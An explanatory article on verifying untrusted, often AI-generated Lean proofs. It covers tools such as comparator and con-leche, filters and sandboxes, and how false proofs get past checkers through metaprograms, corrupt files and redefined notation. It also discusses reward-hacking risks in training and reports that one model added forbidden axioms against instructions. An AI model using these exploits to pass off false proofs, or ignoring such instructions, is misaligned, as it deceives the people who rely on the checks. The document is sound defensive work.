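By default, `leanchecker` starts from the environment that a file's imports provide. If a user checks only `Result`, the tool does not recheck the bad entry from `Tools` and will probably accept the file. Checking every file in the project exposes the problem in `Tools`. So does the `--fresh` option, which starts from an empty environment and replays everything, including the imports, but it runs on a single thread and can be much slower.

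Even a fresh replay relies on the `.olean` files being well-formed. Lean maps these files directly into memory and follows their pointers without checking them, which is how James Hanson's corrupt number got through. The Lean Language Reference still recommends running the tool routinely in a project's automated tests, partly as "a deterrent against simple attacks".

Another limit of replay is that it checks only the declarations in the file and has no record of what the author was supposed to prove. It can't detect that a theorem is missing, as in the `apply?` case, or that `+` has a new meaning.

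### Comparing the proof with a trusted statement

GasStationManager's SafeVerify adds that missing record. The user writes a *target* file with the required definitions and theorems, leaving `sorry` where the proofs should go. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the tool replays the compiled target and the compiled submission, and looks in the submission for each declaration in the target. The name, kind and type have to match, and so does the body of any finished definition. The tool also rejects any theorem that uses an axiom outside the standard three.

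The `apply?` theorems fail this test because the submission contains no theorem with the right name. Jason Rute's `1 + 0 = 0`, where `+` means multiplication, fails because the test compares full formal terms. The two statements look the same on screen, but the target's term refers to Lean's standard addition and the submission's to the author's replacement.

SafeVerify replays the submitted file but not its imports, so it would accept `Result` if `Tools` was already an installed library. A user can change the script to replay the imports as well. A subtler gap affects people who ask for programs along with proofs. If the target fully defines a function g that calls an unfinished function f, SafeVerify lets the submission change the body of g too.

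SafeVerify has two further weaknesses because of how it gets its input. It reads `.olean` files, which carry the risk already described. Someone also has to compile the submission first, which runs the submitter's code on a machine that may also hold the target. The documentation suggests compiling in a sandbox.

### What comparator does

`comparator` has that separation built in. Henrik Böving wrote it at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, with advice from organisers of the AIMO competitions, where AI systems solve mathematics problems for prizes. In Rute's thread about the tool, he said it trusts the challenge file and lets the solution be "arbitrarily evil". Reservoir's *Comparator* describes a run as follows.

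1. The user writes a *challenge* file that states the theorem, and a configuration file that lists the theorem's name and the permitted axioms.
2. `comparator` builds the challenge in a sandbox, and a program called lean4export writes out the result as text.
3. It does the same with the solution. The build and the export each run in a sandbox, in separate processes.
4. It reads both texts and compares every declaration that the theorem's statement depends on, directly or indirectly. The comparison is syntactic, so two expressions that merely compute to the same value don't match.
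5. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
6. It replays the whole solution, imports included, through the kernel.

The split version of the example fails at the last step. The text contains the entry from `Tools` along with everything else, and the kernel rejects it.

The solution's code runs only during its build. A malicious `.olean` file could still take over lean4export when lean4export opens it, but the hijacked exporter can only send text to `comparator`. Böving kept the two in separate processes for this reason. In a shared process, the attacker might have made the tool print its acceptance message directly. It also doesn't matter if the exported text misrepresents the solution, because a valid proof of the challenge proves the theorem regardless of where the text came from.

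The kernel runs in the same process as the rest of `comparator`. Böving argues in the documentation that this is safe because the worst an attacker could do is make the kernel accept a proof it should reject, which would also be possible if the kernel ran in its own process.

When Böving first described `comparator` in October 2025, Joseph Myers asked whether a solution could tamper with Lean's *prelude*, the basic definitions that every file starts from. Böving conceded that it could if the challenge didn't use the altered part, though he thought the attack unlikely. The tool now compares the basic declarations that the kernel treats specially, even if the challenge doesn't mention them.

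The result of this check is reliable only under certain conditions. The challenge and everything it imports must be trustworthy, the sandbox must contain the solution's code, and the kernel must be correct. The user must also never have compiled the solution outside the sandbox, even just to see whether it works, because that could have let its code edit the challenge.

### Why exporting to text helps, and where it stops helping

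An exported proof is a list of lines that describe names, expressions and declarations, and the format cannot express a pointer into memory. The program that reads it rebuilds every object with Lean's ordinary constructors, which turned Hanson's corrupt number into a normal one. It also recalculates the hash codes, so a forged one would disappear too.

An export must be a faithful copy of the proof, so it keeps ill-typed declarations like the one in the Collatz "disproof". Only a different or corrected kernel can catch them at that stage.

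External checkers also can't repeat native evaluation, because they have no access to Lean's compiler. A user who wants this level of checking therefore has to avoid `native_decide` or permit its axioms without a check.

### The burden on the challenge file

Once `comparator` has accepted a proof, the challenge file is the main thing left for a person to read. Rute expected many challenge files to contain mistakes and many proofs to arrive without one. If the file is missing, somebody has to extract a challenge from the finished solution or, as Rute also suggested, restate the theorem independently and use the submitted work to prove the new statement. Böving warned against letting software produce the challenge from an AI's output, since everything else depends on that file.

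The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives two examples of the work involved on his blog, Xena. The first is a one-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and the statement allows a, b and c all to be 0. The second is the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He considered the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right.

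A challenge can also be correct but weaker than the claim it accompanies. Of the 290 papers with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of them announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a commutative algebra problem open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed `comparator` could easily assume that it proved the conjecture.

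Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, so `comparator` lets the challenge leave a definition open. For example, a challenge could ask for a number greater than 37, and the solution could define it as 38. Solvers can easily abuse this. If a challenge asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and the intended answer is `True` or `False`, the solver can fill in the Riemann hypothesis and prove that it is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore requires an additional check of all such answers, possibly by a person.

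### Adding other kernels

`comparator` can also check the same exported text with nanoda, and the user then only has to trust that at least one of the two kernels is correct. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* notes that users can choose which axioms nanoda allows, and Sonny permitted only the standard three. Nanoda then rejected the file with an added axiom and the one with `sorry`, both of which `leanchecker` had accepted. Nanoda crashed on the unchecked proof of `False`. A user checking an untrusted proof can treat that crash as a rejection, since only an explicit acceptance counts.

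Lean 4.35 can run this kind of check with a single command, `lake check`. As De Moura described it in October 2026, the command exports a project and rechecks it with `leanchecker`, all inside a sandbox. The `--inadvisably-no-sandbox` option turns the sandbox off. With `--paranoid`, the command also runs four other kernels, which now come with Lean, and the variant of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupt memory. All of them should reject the example in either form.

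De Moura's description of `lake check` doesn't include a challenge file. The command suits checking your own project, but it doesn't replace `comparator` for checking someone else's proof. `lake check` would accept Sonny's file with the redefined plus sign, as both `leanchecker` and nanoda did, because the proof in that file is valid.

How much protection a second kernel adds depends on how different it is from the first. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete Lean 4 type checker other than the official one. The checker is written in Lean, could check all of Mathlib, and ran 20 to 50 percent slower than the official C++ kernel. But Carneiro derived it directly from the C++ code, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it probably shares some of the same bugs and isn't really independent, which the phantom-parameter bug later confirmed.

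Using more kernels also produces more false alarms. Lean Kernel Arena runs checkers on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones, not counting corner cases where either answer is acceptable. In late November 2026, lean4lean accepted none of the invalid proofs but wrongly rejected seven valid ones, including a large file called `navier-stokes-euler`. When the kernels in a paranoid run disagree, the proof may well be correct, and De Moura asks users to report these disagreements.

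### Kernels that come with a proof

Comparing kernels doesn't help when a false proof gets past all of them. In July, the Collatz "disproof" got past both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. Because bugs were turning up in several checkers, Joachim Breitner wanted one that was proved never to accept a false theorem. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how he got one.

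Carneiro had been working for years on a correctness proof for lean4lean, but its theory wasn't finished. Breitner first tried to avoid needing such a proof. On 30 July, he asked the AI model Claude to turn a copy of nanoda into a *verifying* checker, which would justify each of its steps in a small proof system for set theory. This would justify each proof the checker accepted, but would not prove the checker correct in general. The method interprets each Lean type as a set and each term as a member of the set for its type. When the checker simplified one expression to another, it also had to prove that both denoted the same set-theoretic object.

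After a few weeks, the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use. Much of the extra work was proving facts that an ordinary checker never has to establish. For instance, to apply a function to an argument, the program had to prove again that the function's interpretation was a function and that the argument lay in its domain. Breitner called this the "certification tax" and abandoned the approach.

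His next checker, con-leche, is *verified*, meaning that one proof covers every run. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, in which types are again sets and terms are their members. In such a model, `False` corresponds to the empty set. A proof of `False` would have to be a member of that set, so con-leche can't accept one, however the author produced it.

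The guarantee depends on three other things.

- The set theory used for the model has to be consistent. No proof can do without an assumption of this kind.
- The official Lean kernel checked the consistency proof, so a bug there could in principle have let a faulty proof through. Other kernels reduce this risk. The Arena's tests include a 669 MB file named `con-leche`, probably the exported proof, which nanoda also accepts.
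- Lean's ordinary compiler and runtime turn con-leche into a running program, and nobody has verified them. Candle's guarantee goes further, since it extends to the machine code.

Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, addresses the risk in the compiler. Breitner used AI to write the translation, then proved that it follows con-leche's algorithm using Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean. A bug in Lean's compiler or its large-number library is unlikely to have a counterpart in Rust's, so if both checkers accept a proof, such a bug probably isn't the reason. An error in the consistency proof would still affect both.

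The verified kernels don't yet accept everything they should. In the Arena, con-leche and con-ron each declined six of the 150 valid tests, including the 863 MB project `cedar`. Declining a test is safe, but users of such a project get no verdict.

Lean4lean may soon join them. In October, De Moura expected its verification to take a few more months. In early December, Breitner mentioned rumours that an AI had completed the theory, but nobody had published the result. Lean4lean is a poor second opinion because it follows the official kernel so closely, but for the same reason its proof could be the most informative about the kernel that everyone uses.

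In November 2026, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and people rushing to check it used con-leche. Breitner says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, apart from publicity stunts made to look that way.

### What a recheck costs

Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* uses an export of Mathlib that has 112 million lines and takes up 5.9 GB. The times below are total processor work converted at a fixed rate of six billion instructions per second, so they don't show how much faster a checker runs with several threads.

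| Kernel | Language | What its developers have proved | Work for Mathlib | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official (4.35.0) | C++ | Nothing | 33.7 min | 9.9 GB |
| nanoda | Rust | Nothing | 16.0 min | 5.9 GB |
| lean4lean | Lean | Correctness of some parts | 40.3 min | 9.9 GB |
| con-leche | Lean | Every accepted environment has a model in set theory | 17.0 min | 4.9 GB |
| con-ron | Rust | It follows con-leche's algorithm | 9.6 min | 4.2 GB |

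De Moura reports that con-leche checks Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads. Its proof of consistency evidently doesn't slow it down, since it does about half as much work as the official kernel. Several unverified checkers are faster still, and the fastest in the Arena, nano-lean, needs 63 seconds of processor time.

Checking a single theorem usually takes much less time than that. In October 2025, Böving timed `comparator` on a solution to one of Paul Erdős's problems, and it took 20 seconds on one core. Buzzard had feared it would take an hour. Böving said that the tool rechecks Mathlib too, but the official kernel can't check the whole library in 20 seconds, so this run presumably covered only part of it.

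A 20-second check is fast enough for someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true, but it may be too slow for training an AI model. Jannis Limperg explained that expensive graphics processors sit idle while a checker works through each batch of proofs, and Böving guessed that a check would have to take a second or less. He said the tool could save time by treating every theorem from a trusted library as a permitted axiom and skipping its proof, although it would still have to check the definitions.

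Böving didn't want the official tool, `comparator`, to have a fast mode, because he thought people would again have to ask what a passing result meant. Limperg replied that the developers could document the difference and keep the secure mode as the default. Niels Voss asked that any fast version at least have a different name, so that nobody could say a proof had passed `comparator` when it had passed something weaker. Rute agreed that the slow tool's result should be final, but he expected people to build a fast one anyway.

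That division seems sensible. The shortcut is low-risk if the library is trustworthy, and a training run can tolerate a weaker check as long as the final results go through the stronger one. The `apply?` episode suggests that the fast checker still has to confirm that the theorem exists and send its proof to the kernel.

### Projects of tens of millions of lines

Mathlib has about 2.5 million lines of source code and is no longer the largest Lean project. Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, has over 3 million lines, Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million, and a repository for the general Courtade–Kumar theorem has more than 50 million. De Moura mentions proposals for libraries of a billion lines or more.

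Even the first build is hard for projects of this size. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox on his own machine and quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, and the proof compiled there.

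If size, time and memory grow in proportion to the number of source lines, a project of 50 million lines would produce an export of almost 120 GB. Con-leche would take a little over half an hour to check it with eight threads, and would need about 100 GB of memory. A billion lines would produce 2.4 TB of text, and checking it would take 11 hours and 2 TB of memory. These estimates are rough and could be well off, since AI-written proofs may be more or less dense than Mathlib's. But they suggest that memory and storage will become a problem before time does for a single check. Time would become a problem much sooner for developers who want to recheck a project after every change.

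De Moura writes that the current approach doesn't scale to such projects, and that external checkers will need binary export formats and incremental checking, which processes only what has changed. The Lean FRO is working on both. A binary format would save space, and it need not bring back the dangers of `.olean` files if the checker still builds each object itself instead of loading the file straight into memory. Incremental checking is riskier because the checker has to keep a record of what it has already accepted. If a proof file's code could edit that record during a later build, an attacker could mark a false theorem as checked, and the checker would skip it.

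## Rules that keep a generated file inside the checked fragment

`comparator` lets a submitted file run any code in a sandbox and then checks the result. Many benchmarks and training pipelines also restrict the file to the *checked fragment*, the part of a proof language in which the kernel must accept everything a file contributes. A Lean file in the checked fragment can define objects, state theorems and call tactics from trusted libraries, but it can't define or run its own metaprograms, turn off kernel checking, or replace a definition's compiled code.

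Such rules are useful even alongside a full recheck. The Collatz "disproof" needed a metaprogram, and so did any exploit of the six kernel flaws that OpenAI helped to find in the summer of 2026, so a file in the checked fragment could not have contained either. But DeepSeek's small model wrote its false proofs with ordinary tactics, so a ban on metaprogramming would not have stopped them.

### Searching for forbidden words

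The simplest rule is a text search. In SAIR's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, contestants write programs that decide whether one algebraic law implies another and prove each answer in Lean. The judge rejects any proof that contains one of nine words. Four stand for missing proofs (`sorry`, `admit`, `sorryAx` and `mkSorry`), and two print debugging messages. Another, `run_tac`, runs Lean code in the middle of a proof. The last two, `initialize` and `builtin_initialize`, mark code that runs when another file, possibly the judge's own, imports the submission.

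The list omits `debug.skipKernelTC`, as well as `elab` and `macro`, which define new syntax. SAIR's judge also examines the axioms and declarations a proof depends on, and its tests include attempts to smuggle in declarations and print forged output. A dependency check can still miss an unchecked declaration, as Lean's axiom report does.

A longer list of forbidden words would not solve the problem, because Lean's syntax is extensible and a file can define a command under any name. A metaprogram can also assemble the name of a function or option while it runs, so the forbidden word never appears in the source. A library may already contain a harmless-looking wrapper, as Flyspeck did with `eval`.

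A filter is stronger if it bans everything that can define syntax or run code, because the file then can't disguise banned code. But the list of banned items has to be complete for the exact version of Lean and every library the file can import, and any library can add another command that runs code.

Some features are easier to find in the source than in the compiled file. Reservoir's page on SafeVerify gives `implemented_by` and `extern` as examples, two annotations that make Lean run other code in place of a definition. The kernel ignores them in an ordinary proof, but `native_decide` runs the replacement code. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that `implemented_by` has led to proofs of `False` this way. The annotations also matter to anyone who runs a verified program, because the program that runs may not be the one in the proof.

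*LeanParanoia* checks for both annotations. It has no trusted statement to compare the proof with, so by default it also rejects source text such as `local instance` and `local notation`, which can change what a statement means. SafeVerify and `comparator` don't need that rule because they compare full formal terms.

### Correct proofs that the rules reject

A word search can't distinguish a command from a comment. *HybridProver* (2025) describes reinforcement learning for Isabelle in which a proof that passes gets a reward of 1.0 and a well-formed proof that fails gets 0.2. Outputs that contain "tokens such as sorry" get a penalty of 0.2. If the software looks only for the word, it also penalises a finished proof that contains the comment "no sorry needed".

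Substrings cause similar trouble, since "admit" occurs in "admits". SAIR has 24 tests for how its judge handles word boundaries and substrings, and another 79 that combine attempts to get around the judge with valid proofs it once rejected by mistake. *LeanParanoia* bans local notation, which is common in ordinary mathematics, so users can exempt particular patterns.

*Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?* (Patel, 2025) gives some idea of how many proofs a strict check rejects. Patel had coding agents solve problems from several benchmarks, then ran SafeVerify on the solutions that compiled without `sorry`.

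| Model | Compiled | Passed SafeVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 234 | 203 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 92 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 39 |

Most of the 39 rejected solutions used `native_decide`, which Patel had not told the models to avoid. One solution used it only to compute that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2, which the kernel could easily have checked. Another used it to solve an entire Putnam problem by counting all the cases. Both proofs may be correct, but a benchmark has good reason to reject the second. Sonnet also occasionally added axioms after Patel had told it not to.

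In the same discussion, Eric Wieser pointed out that comparing formal terms can also cause false rejections. The same statement in two files can produce slightly different terms, because Lean's names for some automatically generated declarations depend on what came earlier in the file.

### Parsing the file first

A filter that parses the file avoids the problem with comments. *Isabelle Pool Server* (Ren and Li, 2026) describes a service that checks Isabelle proofs for training runs and AI agents. The service recognises `sorry` and `oops` (which abandons a proof) only where Isabelle would read them as commands, so a comment can neither trigger the check nor hide a real `sorry`.

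To test this, Ren and Li took 200 theorems from Isabelle's analysis library and broke each one in three ways, by replacing the proof with `sorry`, removing its last closing step, or changing the name of a fact to one that doesn't exist. They also included the original theorems and the 93 complete files. The quick check agreed with a fresh Isabelle build in all 890 comparisons. That is good evidence about unfinished and mistaken proofs, but the test didn't include proofs written to deceive the checker.

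A separate guard in the service rejects new axioms, ML commands and commands that access files. The service doesn't check whether a proof establishes the requested statement or which oracles it used, though Ren and Li plan to add both checks.

An *allowlist* names the commands a file may use and excludes all others, including any that the list's author didn't know about. Lean runs each command before parsing the next, so a command can define new syntax for the commands after it. A filter that enforces the allowlist should therefore start with the syntax of the trusted imports, check each command before Lean runs it, and stop at the first one that isn't on the list. If no permitted command can change the syntax, the filter can parse the rest of the file reliably.

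The list has to cover attributes and options as well as commands. A definition on its own is harmless, but an attribute in front of it can register it as a new tactic. The filter also rejects legitimate files that define their own notation or a short custom tactic.

### Letting the model write only the proof

With a *template*, the benchmark writes the statement and everything around it, and the model supplies the proof. This stops the model from changing the theorem. It also leaves no place for extra commands, as long as the software checks that the answer is a single proof. Without this check, an answer pasted into the template can end the proof early and start a new command.

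*s2n-bignum-bench* (Rao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares this to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form becomes a database command. The benchmark has 2,284 HOL Light theorems about cryptographic code that Amazon uses. It runs each answer through an OCaml parser and rejects anything other than a single valid expression.

The benchmark also compares HOL Light's list of axioms before and after the proof. The list always contains HOL Light's own three axioms. An answer that declares a new axiom or uses `CHEAT_TAC`, HOL Light's counterpart of `sorry`, adds to the list. If the list changes, the benchmark marks the answer as cheating.

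A template restricts where the model's code can appear but not what the code does. A single OCaml expression can contain local definitions and call any available function. It could use `Obj.magic` to create a theorem without adding anything to the axiom list, and the answer would pass both checks. Lean and Isabelle have the same weakness. `run_tac` can appear inside a Lean proof and run code with access to the environment, and Isabelle's proof method `tactic` takes ML code.

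A proof body needs its own allowlist of tactics to stay in the checked fragment. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks specify which tactics they permit. For Mathlib, such a list would be long, and someone would have to review it with each new version.

Teachers use templates too. With the *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, an instructor marks the theorems that students have to prove and can set the permitted axioms for each one. In one example, students must derive the law of excluded middle from the rule that "not not p" implies p, without using the axiom of choice. Lean's library derives excluded middle from choice, so a student allowed to use choice could simply cite the library's result. The autograder uses `comparator` to rebuild the proof in a sandbox and check it again, rather than relying on the process that ran the student's file.

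### Agda's safe mode

Agda is a proof assistant and programming language in which users write most proofs directly as programs. Its `--safe` option makes Agda itself enforce the limits. According to Agda's documentation, the option disables features that could lead to a contradiction, including the following:

- `postulate`, which declares an axiom, and the option that accepts unfinished proofs.
- Options and annotations that turn off the checks on recursion, on inductive types and on universe levels.
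- `--rewriting`, which lets users add new rules for computation.
- `--allow-exec`, which lets a file make system calls while Agda checks it.
- The `COMPILE` annotation, which can change what a program does once compiled.

Agda also rejects some combinations of options that it accepts separately. For example, one option lets users prove a principle called univalence, and another assumes K, which contradicts univalence. A text filter would need a rule for every such pair.

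A safe file may import only safe files. This rule would catch the two-file version of Sonny's example, where the false theorem is in an imported file. A benchmark should set the option on the command line, since a submitted file could leave it out.

Safe mode still allows metaprogramming. Agda files can run code that constructs proofs, but Agda type-checks the output and the code can't call the operating system. The guarantee depends on Agda's developers having identified every dangerous feature. It also depends on the whole type checker, because Agda has no small separate kernel. Safe mode also excludes some legitimate work, such as developments that use `--rewriting` carefully.

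### Limiting what the process can reach

LeanEval, a benchmark that Lean's developers host, lets solvers write any Lean code, including metaprograms. It instead controls which files they can supply and what the code can access while it runs.

*Lean Eval*, the project's guide, separates trusted files from those that belong to the solver. The trusted files are the statement, the build settings and `Solution.lean`, which restates the theorem and cites the solver's version as its proof. The solver controls `Submission.lean` and any files in the `Submission` folder. According to LeanEval's *Submit* page, the service copies only the solver's files into a clean workspace, so a solver's edits to the statement or the build settings have no effect. Solvers may use certain outside libraries in their proofs, but problem authors may not use them in statements.

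LeanEval's security document, as of May 2026, reviews each step of the evaluation and finds only one where Lean runs submitted code, the sandboxed build inside `comparator`. To keep it that way, the preparation step must not build anything a solver controls. A change in April 2026 broke this rule, and the developers reversed the change in May.

The document also describes how the developers tested the sandbox:

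- A test submission tries to write to five locations, and only the one inside its own build folder should work. This test runs before every evaluation, because the sandbox program of the time, `landrun`, would silently run without protection on an operating system that didn't support it.
- Another test puts fake passwords and access keys in the parent process and confirms that the submission can't see them. It should see at most five harmless settings.
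- A third test looked at an attack on the gap between the build and the export. A submission would start a background program that outlives the build and then replaces the compiled file. The attack failed because the sandbox allowed Lean to start but no command shell or copying program.

The developers warned that the last result depended on a short list of permitted programs and would need retesting if the list grew. They also listed the use of a single kernel as a weakness. LeanEval has since replaced the `landrun` sandbox with `bubblewrap`, and now requires both Lean's kernel and nanoda to accept every proof.

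LeanEval pins each dependency to an exact commit, which can't change, because whoever controls a branch or version tag can point it at different code. But an old pin also preserves old kernel bugs, so LeanEval supports only a few recent versions of Lean and retires the others.

A limit helps contain a generated Lean file only if it applies to the process that compiles the file. SAIR can run a contestant's Python program in a container with no network, a read-only file system, two gigabytes of memory and at most 64 processes. But the judge compiles the program's Lean output outside that container. For that code, SAIR lists a restricted set of imports, a maximum length and a limit of 300 seconds.

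Limits on the model's own tools serve a different purpose. Rao and colleagues tested GPT-5.3-Codex in a read-only sandbox without a shell or web search. The original proofs are public, so a model with web access could have looked them up.

### Checks fast enough for training

Strict checking is slow at the scale of reinforcement learning. Henrik Böving measured 20 seconds per proof for `comparator`, so checking DeepSeek's 32 attempts at a single problem would take almost 11 minutes of processor time. Rute pointed out that only proofs that compile need the strict check. If four of the 32 compile, the time falls to 80 seconds, still far more than the second or so that Böving thought was practical for training.

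Ren and Li report that Kimina Lean Server, a service built for training, checks about 20 proofs per second on 64 processor cores, or roughly three seconds of processor time per proof, including the build. Much of the saving comes from *warm workers*, processes that keep a library loaded between submissions. In Rute's thread, Jannis Limperg suggested the same approach for an official checker.

In Isabelle Pool Server, handing over a session that is already running takes 2 milliseconds, while starting a new one takes 2 to 6 seconds. A typical check takes about half a second. With 32 workers, the service checked 53 pieces of proof per second once the sessions were running, but only 15 per second when it had to start a new session for each file.

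However, a warm worker can carry state over from one submission to the next. The Isabelle service removes the text of a failed proof, but a rewriting step that looped for two minutes typically left 7 GB of memory in use. Code that changed the checker's functions would be worse, since it could affect the verdict on every later proof. Rules about the file therefore matter more in a pipeline that reuses workers than in one that starts a new process each time.

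Some training setups check very little. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) gives a reward when Lean's verifier accepts the whole proof and ignores warnings. Lean reports `sorry` as a warning, so this reward needs a separate check for unfinished proofs. Users of the commercial Lean checking service documented in Axiom's *verify proof* can open a similar gap by listing lemmas that may contain `sorry`. The service then also ignores errors and forbidden axioms in those lemmas.

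Böving's more careful way to save time is to treat a trusted library's theorems as axioms. Suppose a submission cites Mathlib's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Normally the export contains the proofs of that theorem and of every lemma it depends on, and the kernel checks them all. With Böving's shortcut, the export contains only the theorem's statement, labelled as an axiom, and the checker adds its name to the permitted axioms for that run. The export must still include definitions in full, because later proofs may need to unfold them.

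The shortcut's safety depends on how the checker recognises library theorems. If the checker relied on the submission's data, a metaprogram could add a false theorem and label it as part of Mathlib. The checker should instead compare each statement with its own copy from a clean build of the library.

Even then, a check might take longer than a second. Böving said `comparator` spends most of its time building, exporting and reading files before the kernel starts. A smaller export would be quicker to write and read, but the sandboxed build would still take time. A fast checker would probably also need a warm worker.

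Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that training pipelines use the strictest possible check for rewards. A compromise that takes less computation is to use a fast check for every reward and run the full one on a random sample of the rewarded proofs. If one rewarded proof in a hundred is false, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including a false one. If one in a thousand is false, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000, which takes about 17 hours of processor time at 20 seconds per proof. That is practical in a large training run, and the sampling addresses Rute's worry that a model might turn off the kernel too rarely for anyone to notice.

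### A policy for a small Lean benchmark

Suppose a research group wants to train a model on 100 undergraduate-level theorems and publish its scores on a separate set of 50. The model returns one file per problem. The following rules would suit this setup.

1. **The group owns the statement, the imports and the build settings.** The service copies the model's file into a clean workspace and ignores any others. Otherwise the model could prove an easier theorem, and build settings can themselves run code.
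2. **The model's file may contain only definitions, lemmas, theorems and the commands that organise them.** An allowlist, applied before Lean runs anything, rejects new syntax, custom tactics and commands that run code. Undergraduate problems rarely need these, and without them the file can't edit the environment or exploit the kernel bugs that need a metaprogram.
3. **The allowlist also covers attributes, options and tactics.** The only options a file may set are those for time and recursion limits. The tactic list leaves out `run_tac`, which runs code, and search tactics such as `apply?`, which belong in an unfinished proof.
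4. **Only the three standard axioms are allowed.** This excludes `sorry` and `native_decide`. The group should tell the model so in the prompt, since many of the rejections Patel saw were avoidable.
5. **Every build runs in a sandbox.** It has no network access or passwords, can write only to its own build folder, and has limits on time and memory. The allowlist may have a gap, and the sandbox limits the damage if a file gets past it.
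6. **During training, workers may stay warm, but the service restarts them regularly.** The fast check must still confirm that the theorem exists with the right statement and send its proof to the kernel. Restarts clear leftover memory and limit how many verdicts a corrupted worker can affect.
7. **The full check decides every published score.** `comparator` runs in a fresh workspace with two kernels. The group also runs it on a random sample of rewarded proofs during training, to find out whether the model has learned to exploit the fast check.
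8. **The group pins exact versions of Lean, Mathlib and the checkers, and updates them on a schedule.** Pins make scores reproducible, and updates bring in fixes for kernel bugs. After an update, the group reruns the full check on the proofs behind its published scores.
9. **No problem leaves a definition for the model to fill in.** `comparator` can't tell a real answer from one that restates the question, and with only 150 problems the group can easily rewrite such a problem with a fixed answer.
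10. **The service records which rule each rejected file broke and keeps the file.** People can then find correct proofs that the rules excluded and adjust the allowlist. The same record would show whether the model ever tries to run its own code or turn off the kernel.
11. **The group tests the whole system before using it and after every change.** The tests include known false proofs, among them Sonny's files and an `apply?` example, and a set of unusual but correct proofs. A judge that rejected everything would pass the first set.

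## Should proof files lose access to metaprogramming?

A benchmark can ban metaprogramming from the files it accepts without affecting anyone else's work. After the Collatz "disproof" of July 2026, some people suggested that Lean itself should remove or restrict metaprogramming. Arthur Adjedj had proposed a narrower restriction in 2023, within 90 minutes of Limperg's demonstration that a metaprogram could put a false theorem into the environment.

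### The argument for restriction

1. Metaprograms run in the same process as the kernel.
2. Some of the interfaces they can use add declarations that the kernel has not checked.
3. Few proofs need those interfaces.
4. Lean should therefore close them.

Adjedj's version depends mainly on the unchecked interfaces and hardly at all on the shared process. In Limperg's thread, Adjedj proposed making `addDecl` the only way to change the environment, so that users could neither add unchecked declarations nor remove existing ones. They would keep their tactics, notation and custom commands, which can work by building proof terms and submitting them. Floris van Doorn hoped for a looser rule that would still let metaprograms edit the environment but have the kernel check each new entry immediately, when a proof used it, or when Lean wrote the file to disk.

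Adjedj's rule would have stopped Limperg's `falso`, the false constructors and the deleted constants. Lean would also have to drop `debug.skipKernelTC`, which makes `addDecl` skip the kernel. But the rule would not have stopped the Collatz file. VulnCheck notes that the kernel accepted the faulty type through the ordinary `addDecl`, with checking at its maximum. James Hanson's corrupt number got in the same way. To block both, Lean would have to stop proof files from running their own code at all.

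### The proof-compiler view

Nobody in these discussions argues that it is safe to run metaprograms in the same process as the kernel. Sebastian Ullrich called the arrangement "inherently problematic for absolute soundness", and Lean's August 2026 release notes describe a malicious metaprogram in the kernel's process as "already known to be unsafe". Mario Carneiro agrees, but he would move the kernel out of the shared process and leave the metaprograms as they are.

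Carneiro calls a proof assistant a *proof compiler*. It should try to produce correct proofs, but only a separate checker, running in its own process, decides whether they are correct. He allows one exception, for a host language whose type system has no escape hatches, and says C++, Lean and OCaml don't qualify.

If Carneiro is right, an unchecked entry in the environment is a defect in the compiler's output, which the checker will reject. The weakness of this view is that people have to know that the checker is a separate program and run it. Peiran Wu, who was about to start a Lean study group, had heard that "if it compiles, it's correct" and learned only from this thread that compiling and checking are distinct. Jireh Loreaux, who shares Carneiro's view, admitted that Lean 4 users had so far been using the assistant as the checker.

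Shreyas Srinivas asked why the kernel couldn't always run as a separate server, and guessed that the reason was delay. Nobody confirmed the guess. A server would protect the kernel's memory, but the process that displays the server's answers would still be running the author's code, so a file could show a check mark even if the server had rejected the proof.

### User control

Adam Topaz and Kim Morrison resist the restriction for a different reason. They think users should control their own tools. Lean (2026), a presentation about the system, attributes Lean's "unprecedented extensibility" to its developers writing it in Lean. Morrison said that Lean is a general-purpose programming language whose users are meant to be able to manipulate environments, and that anyone who wants only a verifier should use one.

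This is a good defence of metaprogramming in general but a weak one of unchecked additions. Adjedj pointed out that the one exception Topaz made, for adding a proof of `False`, was exactly the proposal. Lean needs to load compiled libraries without rechecking them, but Lean's own code should do that, not a proof file. Carneiro meant to reassure people when he said that nobody uses the low-level functions in practice, but his remark also supports Adjedj.

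### De Moura's reply

De Moura calls the 2026 suggestion "misguided". A ban on metaprogramming would have forced the author to go through Lean's elaborator, which would have rejected the faulty Collatz type. But the elaborator is untrusted by design, so soundness can't depend on it to reject bad terms. He adds that an attacker can bypass it by writing `.olean` files directly or modifying memory. The kernel has to reject ill-typed declarations by itself, "in its own process".

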